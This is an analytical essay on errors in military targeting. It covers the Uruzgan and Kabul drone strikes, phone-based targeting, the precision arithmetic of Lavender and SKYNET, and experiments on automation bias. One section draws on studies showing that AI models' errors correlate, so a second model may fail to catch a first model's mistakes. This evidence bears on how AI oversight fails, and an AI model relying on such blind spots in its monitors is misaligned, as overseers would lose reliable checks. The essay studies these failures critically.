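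Also at 7:40, the ground team announced that its captain had made a positive identification. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed reprint of David Cloud's reporting for the *Los Angeles Times*, lists his grounds as the weapons, "the demographics of the individuals" and the intercepted calls. But the travellers had no weapons, and the calls were between other people. The only remaining ground was the demographics, meaning the belief that nearly everyone in the vehicles was a man old enough to fight. That belief was also wrong, because the travellers included several women and as many as four children under six.

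The helicopters attacked at about 8:45. By then the vehicles had been driving west, away from Khod, for almost three hours and were 21 kilometres from the village. The drone crew had explained the change of direction as an attempt to outflank the Americans. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing of the kind women wore. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the travellers' villages counted 23, including boys aged three and four.

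Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, found that everyone involved had assumed all adult males, and even teenagers old enough to fight, were legitimate targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quoted his finding that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. General Robert Otto, who investigated for the Air Force, wrote that the crew's faulty communications allowed adolescents "to be transformed into military aged males". McHale also blamed the command posts, which had enough information to conclude that the vehicles posed no imminent threat. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others.

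McHale thought that the attack might not have happened if the crew had passed on the screeners' reports accurately. Holder considers that probably true, but points out that the controller did hear about the children. The controller asked whether they were old enough to fight instead of doubting the target. Holder argues that the Americans concentrated on meeting the criteria for a lawful strike and never seriously considered that the people might not be insurgents. He does not claim that they knew they were attacking civilians. The crew's use of the term "positive identification" supports his reading. They mostly used it for spotting a rifle, and sometimes a military-age male, not for a judgement about the target as a whole. McHale criticised this misuse, though he found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement.

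Extra staff did not solve the problem. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, describes how the Florida unit doubled the staff at every position as the number of vehicles and passengers grew. Gregory calls this wise, but the additional screeners were watching the same video, and he notes that doubling up could not widen the camera's narrow field of view.

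The NATO-led command in Afghanistan said that its forces did not attack people for being of military age, and that they required a hostile act or hostile intent. Colonel Roger Turner, who had commanded a Marine regiment in Helmand province, said Marines did not treat a man as hostile just for carrying a gun, because off-duty Afghan soldiers and police sometimes went armed and out of uniform. McChrystal banned the term "military-age male" shortly after Uruzgan because it implied that every adult man was a combatant, but Type Investigations found it in later military documents.

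### Confirming the phone

In other cases, US forces had a suspect's name but did not know where he was, so they looked for his phone. The Intercept (2014) described the method from NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked and from interviews with an anonymous former drone operator. The operator had served on a Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) task force that hunted high-value targets.

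A device on the drone imitated a phone mast and made the suspect's phone connect to it. JSOC's system, code-named GILGAMESH, could then locate the SIM card or handset to within about 30 feet. The drone's camera watched that spot until the strike. The operator said the NSA often selected targets by analysing a SIM card's activity, without using the content of the calls.

The analyst needs to know whether the suspect is there and whether he is a lawful target. Locating the phone establishes neither, so the analyst still has to assume that the number belongs to the suspect, that he is carrying the phone at that moment, and that the intelligence about him is right. If each assumption were correct 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be correct only 73 per cent of the time, even if the phone's location were exact.

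The operator described several ways the person holding the phone could be someone other than the suspect. Some suspects had as many as 16 SIM cards associated with them. Others did not know that anyone was tracking them and lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. Some Taliban leaders knew about the tracking and had their men put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and take out different ones when they left. The operator said that after a strike the Americans knew the phone had been there, "but we don't know who's behind it, who's holding it." Ten years later, B. described the same mistake in Gaza.

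A second source of intelligence could have caught the mistake, and the operator said that every strike needed at least two sources. But both sources often relied on NSA data. JSOC had almost no informants in Yemen, so it used the phone signal to find the target and the drone's video to confirm his identity. The crew used the signal to aim the camera, so the video showed whoever had the phone. An informant who knew the suspect's face could have reported that someone else had it. The operator therefore thought mistakes were more likely in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan than in Afghanistan, where the Americans had more people on the ground.

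He was also adamant that the method had killed terrorists and people who helped to plant roadside bombs. Caitlin Hayden, a spokesperson for the National Security Council, said that US assessments were "not based on a single piece of information", but would not say whether strikes ever went ahead without human intelligence. The operator estimated that signals intelligence triggered almost 90 per cent of the strikes and night raids he worked on in Afghanistan. Both statements could be true, because an operation triggered by signals intelligence may also rest on other evidence. The operator's account of how the NSA chose targets has little independent support. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force sensor operator who also spoke to The Intercept, confirmed that targets changed their SIM cards but said that drone crews had little idea where their intelligence came from.

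The Intercept published another set of leaked documents, the Drone Papers, in October 2015. Statewatch's *The Drone Papers* lists them, including one called "Geolocation Watchlist" and another on Operation Haymaker, a campaign in Afghanistan. The set also contains a 2013 study in which a Pentagon intelligence task force recommended capturing and interrogating more suspects because killing them meant losing intelligence. Captors can also question the man who was holding the phone and discover that he is the wrong man, which is impossible once a drone strike has killed him. The journalist Gareth Porter found that US forces released within days more than 80 per cent of the supposed Taliban fighters they captured in special operations raids. This figure can't be used as an error rate for phone tracking, because raiders also detained people who happened to be there, and some of those released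 may have been insurgents.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. US forces expected another attack. General Frank McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that they received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats over 36 hours, some of them conflicting (U.S. Central Command, 2021). One recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

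On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that US intelligence associated with ISIS-K. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52. Two men got out and collected a bag from a third man, and the drones followed the car when it left. McKenzie maintained that the compound was connected to ISIS-K and said that militants launched rockets from it the next day. His staff needed to know whether the driver was working for ISIS-K, but they knew only that his car matched a description and had stopped at a suspicious address.

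The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Over eight hours he picked up passengers, stopped at offices and moved bags and containers in and out of the trunk. One stop was at a compound with the office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation. Around the time the men unloaded the trunk there, a separate report said that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies. The Americans later watched men load the car and took the items for explosives. When a man walked up to the car in the last compound, about three kilometres from the airport, the Americans took him for an accomplice.

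The missile hit at 4:53 p.m. It killed Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin and five other children, whose names and ages the Center for Civilians in Conflict published. Seven of the ten dead were under 18, and three of those were two or three years old. The team that ordered the strike had reported only two adult men at the scene. It also took a large fireball as a sign of explosives in the car, but analysts later judged the most likely cause to be a propane tank behind the car.

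Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quoted him attributing the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it too. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reported that Said also faulted the team's interpretation of the intelligence.

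McKenzie stressed that this "was not a rushed strike", because the team had followed the car for eight hours and checked what it saw against other intelligence. Later in the same briefing, he said that his forces lacked the time to study the target's pattern of life, meaning his normal routine. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to follow a car but too short to learn that its driver does much the same thing every working day. Watching for longer also gave the team more innocent events to misinterpret. To test its theory, the team would have had to ask whether an innocent aid worker's day would have looked any different.

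The evidence about the children was much briefer. Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said's investigators found a child on the video from two minutes before the launch, but describes the clues as fleeting. A figure in a recording is easier to find when one knows where to look, so this part of the failure is more understandable than the misreading of Ahmadi's day.

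Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which he called "very unique" because the team was working quickly and under serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that his account still raised profound questions about the programme's methods. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin", but the full review is classified, so that claim is difficult to judge. In Uruzgan eleven years earlier, a different crew had read innocent behaviour as hostile in much the same way, which is a reason to doubt that the Kabul error was unique. But investigators examined both attacks because they had gone wrong, so the two cases cannot show how often such errors occur.

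### Strikes held back

Defenders of drones argue that long surveillance by many people usually prevents mistakes. Gonzalez, a former sensor operator, told Coffee or Die Magazine that "multiple eyes" had watched every engagement he took part in, and that the Kabul deaths shocked him. Senior officers also say that drones have greatly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, an account of a 2011 strike in which a drone killed two American servicemen by mistake.

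A good test of the defenders' claim would be the strikes that crews cancelled after watching a target long enough to learn that he was harmless. Few such cases are public, since a cancelled strike leaves no deaths to investigate. The Uruzgan record contains a partial example. The ground team wanted to attack the vehicles from the start, but the AC-130 crew could not verify that they were hostile and held fire, so the rules worked as intended at that point. The AC-130 crew then suggested that the Predator take a look with its better camera, and the controller sent it to search for weapons. Over the next few hours the Predator crew reported the rifles that the team needed to justify an attack, so the AC-130's restraint delayed the attack but did not prevent it.

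The 2002 strike in Yemen shows how checking the sex of a car's passengers can prevent a strike. If the official's account is accurate, the CIA would have spared al-Harithi's car had the women been in it. Such a rule can save women and the men travelling with them, but it does not protect an innocent man whose companions are all men.

### How these cases compare with AI recommendations

Lavender's reviewers and the drone crews started from similar evidence. Someone resembled a militant because of a phone record, a visit to a suspicious compound or his presence in a group of men on a road before dawn, and the reviewer had to decide whether he was one. Both groups of reviewers were far from the target and knew little about his ordinary life. They could also check the same fact twice without noticing, as when a camera confirmed that somebody was standing where the phone was.

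These cases differ from the review of AI recommendations mainly in who first became suspicious. People first suspected the convoy in Uruzgan and Ahmadi's Corolla in Kabul, then defended their own theories. A reviewer of an AI recommendation starts with a suspicion produced by software, and may accept it because the software has usually been right. The NSA had moved some way towards this kind of review with SKYNET, a program that scored phone users in Pakistan.

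Human suspicions are easier to reconstruct afterwards than software scores. The Uruzgan transcript records the two minutes in which the description changed from "possible children" to adolescents, and McHale could ask the people involved what they had been thinking. A score may come with no usable explanation. But an army can test scoring software on a sample of known cases before using it, as the Israeli army partly did with Lavender, and no comparable test exists for one crew's hunch about one convoy.

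The drone teams also had several people watching video for hours, while B. spent about 20 seconds on each name. Longer reviews would therefore not fix the problem in Gaza unless reviewers also looked for evidence that the target was innocent. The Uruzgan crew's mistaken reasoning put the people in three vehicles at risk, but a scoring system that treats a shared phone or a change of address as a sign of militancy applies the same mistake to everyone in its data.

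## What a one-attribute check can and cannot detect

Confirming that a target is a man helps a reviewer only if a fair number of the people the software wrongly recommends are women. Doctors use arithmetic to decide how much a positive test should change a diagnosis, and the same arithmetic works for targets. It is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If 90 of every 100 recommendations are correct, the odds that any one is correct are 9 to 1.

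Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the rule: the odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by a number called the likelihood ratio. For a strike recommendation that passes the check, the rule becomes:

odds after the check = odds before the check × P(attribute | true target) / P(attribute | false positive)

P(attribute | true target) is the probability that a true target has the attribute, and P(attribute | false positive) is the same probability for a false positive. If the attribute is equally common in both groups, the ratio of the first probability to the second is 1, and finding the attribute leaves the odds that the target is real unchanged. If every true target has it and only one false positive in twenty does, the ratio is 20, and finding it raises odds of 9 to 1 to 180 to 1.

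A man's voice may be only weak evidence that the person a reviewer is listening to is a fighter. The software selects people who resemble fighters, so nearly all the civilians it selects by mistake may be men. It is easy to overestimate the evidence by comparing true targets with civilians in general, about half of whom are female.

### The Lavender figures

Abraham's sources reported that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. If that held for all 37,000 of its potential targets, 33,300 recommendations were correct and 3,700 were false positives. Suppose that every true target was a man, as the army assumed, and that reviewers never misjudged a voice. Let *m* be the share of the false positives who were men. Every true target then passes the check, as does a share *m* of the false positives, so the likelihood ratio for passing is 1/*m*.

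| Share of false positives who are men (*m*) | Likelihood ratio | Errors caught | Errors left | Precision after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1,850 | 1,850 | 94.7% |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 740 | 2,960 | 91.8% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 185 | 3,515 | 90.5% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 3,700 | 90.0% |

If half the people the software wrongly identified were women, the check would catch half of the errors. If 95 per cent of them were men, the check would raise precision by only half a percentage point and leave 3,515 errors.

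Nobody has published a figure for *m*, but the mistakes the officers described suggest it was high. Someone who shares a name and nickname with a male militant is almost certainly a man. Police officers and civil defence workers are probably mostly men. B. blamed most of the mistakes on passed-on phones, and in his examples the new holder was always male. Some of the militants' relatives Lavender flagged may have been women, and another officer mentioned people giving a phone to "a friend or a wife". The check could catch the cases involving women, but if B. was right about the most common mistake, *m* was above one half even without counting police and namesakes.

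By the same rule, raising precision from 90 to 99 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of 11, because the odds must rise from 9:1 to 99:1. A check that passed every true target would have to stop ten of every eleven false positives. Checking for a man's voice could do that only if ten of every eleven false positives were women.

### What the 90 per cent sample left open

These calculations treat 90 per cent as an exact figure for the whole list, but it was an estimate from a sample whose size Abraham gives only as several hundred. If the sample was 300, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the true precision could plausibly have been anywhere from 86.6 to 93.4 per cent. A list of 37,000 would then contain roughly 2,400 to 5,000 false positives. The margin of error is about seven times the half-point gain from the sex check when *m* is 0.95. To measure precision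 to within half a point, the army would have needed a sample of nearly 14,000.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not changes in the score at which the army treated someone as a target. B. said the army lowered that threshold when it ran short of targets. Habibzadeh describes the same trade-off in medicine, where a lower cut-off finds more sick people but also flags more healthy ones.

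Suppose, using invented figures, that the sample came from a list of 20,000 names with 90 per cent precision, so 2,000 were wrong. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 names, of which only 70 per cent are correct. This adds 5,100 errors and lowers the whole list's precision to 81 per cent. An officer who still relies on the sample's 90 per cent figure will expect 3,700 errors among the 37,000 names, when there are 7,100. If the added errors were largely police and civil defence staff, as B.'s account suggests, most were probably men, so the sex check would pass them.

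The sample tested affiliation, so it could not detect phones that had changed hands. If one in ten of the correctly identified men had given his phone to someone else, that would add 3,330 errors to the original 3,700. Listening to the voice is most useful here because it gives some evidence of who has the phone now.

### SKYNET and the base rate

A program with a tiny error rate can still misidentify most of the people it flags when the people it is meant to find are very rare. SKYNET, the NSA program that scored phone users in Pakistan, is an example. The June 2012 slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) describe an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders among about 55 million phone identifiers seen there. NSA analysts measured some 80 features of how each phone moved and made calls, then looked for phones that behaved like those of known couriers.

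The analysts had seven couriers. For each one, they trained the software on the other six and tested whether it could pick out the missing courier from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, whose users they assumed were innocent. When they set the threshold so that the software missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. They then added training examples taken from phone numbers in intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

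A false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent across 55 million phones means 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 per cent means 4,400. *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016) gives 15,000 for the lower rate because it applies that rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones that the NSA had scanned.

The number of flagged phones that belonged to couriers depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knows. Suppose there were 1,000 and the software found half of them. At the higher false-alarm rate, the list would contain 500 couriers and 99,000 other people, a precision of about 0.5 per cent. At the lower rate, precision would be about 10 per cent. Checking that each person was a man would hardly help. If 95 per cent of the people wrongly flagged were men, the check would raise precision at the lower rate from 10.2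 to 10.7 per cent.

If Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million people, its false-alarm rate was about 0.16 per cent, close to SKYNET's first result. Yet nine in ten of its recommendations would have been correct, because members of armed groups were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. A commander can therefore learn almost nothing from a false-alarm rate without also knowing this background frequency, which statisticians call the base rate. Habibzadeh notes that most clinicians misinterpret the equivalent medical figures, so officers who made the same mistake would not be unusual.

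SKYNET's low rates are also uncertain. In a test on 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is eight phones, and a few more or fewer would change the national estimate by thousands. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that seven couriers were too few to train and test a model. He also said that if the NSA had tested the software on the records it was trained on, its assessment was "completely bullshit". The slides describe leaving each courier out of the training data for testing, so his second objection does not seem to apply to the seven couriers.

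Ball's point about the small number of couriers is much harder to answer, since with only seven, each one changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The seven also came from a known group, so the test could not show whether the software would find couriers who behaved differently. Ball was milder in comments to SC Magazine, calling the algorithm good but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

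As evidence of success, the NSA cited the fact that it was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, when a random 500 would have included fewer than one. That is much better than chance, but it does not show what the other 479 users were doing. The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore apparently belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to interview militants. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, and a reviewer who checked only that he was a man would have passed him.

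George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, pointed out to Grothoff and Porup that the NSA could have used the classifier on a narrower group, such as people within two steps of a known suspect. In a group of 20,000 that included 200 couriers, the classifier would flag 100 couriers and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, only 36 other people. His point is sound, but the false-alarm rate would probably be higher in such a group, because a militant's innocent neighbours and cousins resemble him more than random Pakistanis do. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies that found a similar effect in medical tests, which gave healthy people more false alarms where the disease was more common.

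No public evidence shows that the United States carried out a strike based on SKYNET's output alone. The analysts called their results preliminary, and they were looking for couriers, who can be more useful to follow than to kill. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, such programs were more likely one of several sources available to human analysts. Grothoff and Porup's suggestion that the program may have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people is speculation. The slides are useful here for their arithmetic, which applies whatever the NSA did with the list.

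### What makes a second check informative

A check is informative only if it separates true targets from the particular false positives the AI system produces. Its errors must also be independent of the system's, meaning the check is no more likely to fail on a person the system misjudged than on anyone else.

The difference independence makes can be calculated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judged the same claims. The share of false claims that both models accept is:

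shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5 per cent of false claims. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both accept 5 per cent, ten times as many, although neither model has become less accurate.

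For Lavender the range would be even wider. A second source that wrongly incriminates 5 per cent of Gaza's civilians would support only 185 of Lavender's 3,700 false positives if the two systems' errors were independent. If it also confirmed every true target, precision would rise to 99.4 per cent. But the 3,700 are such a small share of the population that the second source could support all of them and still be wrong about only 5 per cent of civilians, which would leave precision at 90 per cent.

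An army therefore has to measure a second source's accuracy on the people its software has flagged, not on the whole population. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with tests done in sequence. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests are dependent, the accuracy of the second varies with the result of the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes independence as a strong assumption, and as the simplest one when researchers have studied each test only in isolation.

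*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this problem in software security by dividing the rate at which a reviewer misses a system's own flaws by the rate at which the reviewer misses flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer's failures are independent of the system's. The same test works for the sex check. If testers planted random civilians among the recommendations, the check would wrongly pass about half of them, because about half are male. If it passes 95 per cent of Lavender's own errors, the ratio is 1.9, so the check misses errors nearly twice as often in use as it would in the trial.

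Human reviewers are not automatically independent either. Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair, such as a reviewer and a machine, and that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is already less independent of it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a small mammography experiment in which the radiologists' errors matched the software's in six of the seven cases where it made a wrong suggestion. Lavender's reviewers always knew that the software had marked the person they were listening to.

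Adding a second AI model may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. On another measure, the share rose slightly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies tested language models, not targeting software, but they are a reason to measure shared errors instead of assuming that a different supplier prevents them.

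### Sex, age, a second source and direct observation

The checks that armies have used, or could use, differ in which errors they can catch.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, including a wife who has the target's phone | All civilian men |
| Age | Children, if the reviewer can judge age | All adult civilians |
| Second intelligence source | People the software misjudged, if the source knows about them in some other way | Errors in any data that both used |
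| Direct observation | The wrong person with the phone, or an absent target | Civilians whose behaviour looks suspicious |

Checking age as well as sex would have caught some of the minors whom Lavender marked, but the gain would have been modest if most false positives were grown men. If 3,515 errors remained after the sex check and a tenth of them were boys, a perfect age check would remove about 350 and raise precision to 91.3 per cent. Age is also harder to judge than sex, as the crew in Uruzgan showed when they reclassified children as adolescents within minutes.

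A second intelligence source can catch many more errors than a one-attribute check. The Israeli army reportedly went from using two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. If each piece would wrongly support one in five false positives, independently of the other and of Lavender, two pieces would leave 148 of the 3,700 errors, and one would leave 740, five times as many.

How much a second source adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. An informant who knows a man from his street can contradict the phone data, but an informant's report is weaker evidence if an analyst sought it out to support a high score. Reviewers also need to know where a report came from. A former senior military official told The Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not include this information, so a commander might count the same evidence twice.

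Direct observation can establish who has the phone if the observer knows the target's face. It is less reliable for establishing whether that person is a combatant. A suspicious act is weaker evidence the more often innocent people do the same thing. Zemari Ahmadi loading containers into a car in Kabul was weak evidence that he was a bomber, because an aid worker is about as likely to do that as a bomber. Seeing a man fire a rocket would be far stronger evidence, because civilians hardly ever do it.

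The stronger checks also reject some true targets, because the army may have no informant who knows a junior fighter and no chance to watch him. If a second source confirmed 60 per cent of true targets and 3 per cent of false positives, its likelihood ratio would be an excellent 20, but the army would have to give up 13,320 of the 33,300 true targets or look for more evidence about them. Checking for a man's voice rejects almost no true targets and catches few errors, because nearly everyone on the list passes.

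### Whether a weak check is better than none

An army that has only 20 seconds per name should use them to listen to the voice, because on the numbers alone, catching some errors is better than catching none. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Even if *m* is 0.95, reviewers would find 185 errors, or one for every 67 minutes of work, and each error found might spare a woman and the family in the house with her.

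The gain is so small that a slight change elsewhere could cancel it. Suppose commanders accept a slightly lower threshold because they know a human is reviewing each name. If 70 per cent of the added names are correct and 95 per cent of the errors are men, about 650 extra names, less than 2 per cent of the original 37,000, would add as many undetected errors as the check removed from the original list. No public evidence establishes that Israeli commanders lowered the threshold for this reason, and B. attributed the change to pressure for more targets. But a check this weak gives the reviewer, and the commander who relies on the approval, very little reason for extra confidence.

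The army could keep the small benefit and avoid much of the false assurance by recording exactly what the reviewer did. If the record read "male voice heard" instead of "reviewed by an analyst", a commander could see that nobody had yet checked whether the man was a fighter.

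## Why reviewers stop looking for errors

According to B., Lavender's reviewers looked for mistakes at first but checked less as the software kept getting things right. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with less scrutiny than its accuracy or the stakes warrant. The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

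Writers on military AI often take automation bias for granted. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated this assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence. He points out that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Researchers have looked for both tendencies in simulated targeting tasks, with conflicting results.

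### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets taking a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In each test round, they gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

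The main result comes from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the guide. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task. The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to include rounds in which the algorithm was right. Cadets were, sensibly, nearly twice as likely to change an answer if the survey described the adviser as extensively tested instead of still in testing. It hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

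Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that this aversion was the more common failure. That conclusion is doubtful, because they classed 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds as aversion. If the advice was correct in about half of the 516, the cadets would have rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. The 229 more likely include many rounds in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change, since cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right. The researchers say their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer.

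The experiment is good evidence that future officers can resist bad advice from software when they can see the relevant facts for themselves. It is much weaker evidence about officers at war. The cadets typically spent 12 minutes on the survey for a little course credit, and nobody died if they were wrong. They faced the tight seven-second limit a few times, not dozens of times a day for weeks with a commander waiting. An aircraft's tail also helps to identify it, but B. could not tell from a man's voice whether he was a fighter. Kahn and colleagues also could not establish that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets already knew more about AI than the civilians, who had answered three years earlier.

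The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each country, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). The estimated chance that people would change an answer after an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers after more than a quarter of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect practice score.

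About half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the people who relied on the algorithm most were those who knew a little about AI. A short introductory course could conceivably make a reviewer more likely to defer to the algorithm, although Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

### When people cannot check the advice

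*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which kind it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed at random, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They had already read a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

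In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, they did so 67.3 per cent of the time. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. The robot's disagreement lowered accuracy from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The robot's humanlike manner explained little of this, because people reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers even when the disagreement came from a version that gave its verdicts in a text box.

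Some of this deference was reasonable. The participants had only a faint memory to rely on and rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they couldn't learn that the robot's answers were guesses. The robot had said it was fallible, but it could still have been more reliable than their memory. Participants who kept their answers had also been more confident in them, averaging 66 in the laboratory compared with 49 for those who changed theirs.

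The difference between this result and the cadets' is less surprising given that the cadets could compare the picture with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had nothing to check the robot against. A Lavender reviewer who had not looked at the raw intelligence was in much the same position as those participants. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they want researchers to repeat it with soldiers and police officers.

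### Trainee officers and Israeli soldiers

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports a test of trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, acting as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on foot. In each clip, someone walked into view and took out a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label of the kind that image-recognition software produces, some had an incorrect label and some had none.

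The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. They again found no significant effect. With groups this small, they could have missed a moderate one.

The trainees made many mistakes on their own. The researchers estimated that, in the clear footage, trainees would make the right decision about 94 per cent of the time when a figure in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the figure held an unusually shaped camera, which means that most would shoot. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions, and the trainees remained confident even when they were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the software after its first error. Some said the clips felt slow, and Boshuijzen-van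 Burken and colleagues accept that people in a hurry might have relied on the labels more.

The largest experiment with military participants was Israeli. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler planned to give military personnel intelligence about a target from either software or human analysts and compare their decisions. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the results in July 2026 as *Black Box Warfare*. The researchers had reconstructed a real targeting system's interface and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 people. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found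 no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to software. But people can approve fewer strikes on a machine's advice than on a human's and still fail to notice which recommendations are wrong. Suppose reviewers approve 80 per cent of a human analyst's recommendations and 70 per cent of the software's, without regard to whether they are correct. They show algorithm aversion, but their review leaves precision unchanged. Participants were also more willing to approve the software's recommendations when they knew more about them, but this is an improvement only if the extra approvals went to correct recommendations.

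People may also behave better when they know that researchers are watching. When Schneier (2026) posted the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a commenter raised this possibility and noted that the result fits poorly with the reports of 20-second approvals. Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, none of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but people who defer to a machine may well believe that they agree with it.

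### Nine correct recommendations in ten

In the cadet, drone and Australian experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time. Lavender reviewers worked with software that the army believed was wrong one time in ten, and a machine's accuracy affects how closely people check it.

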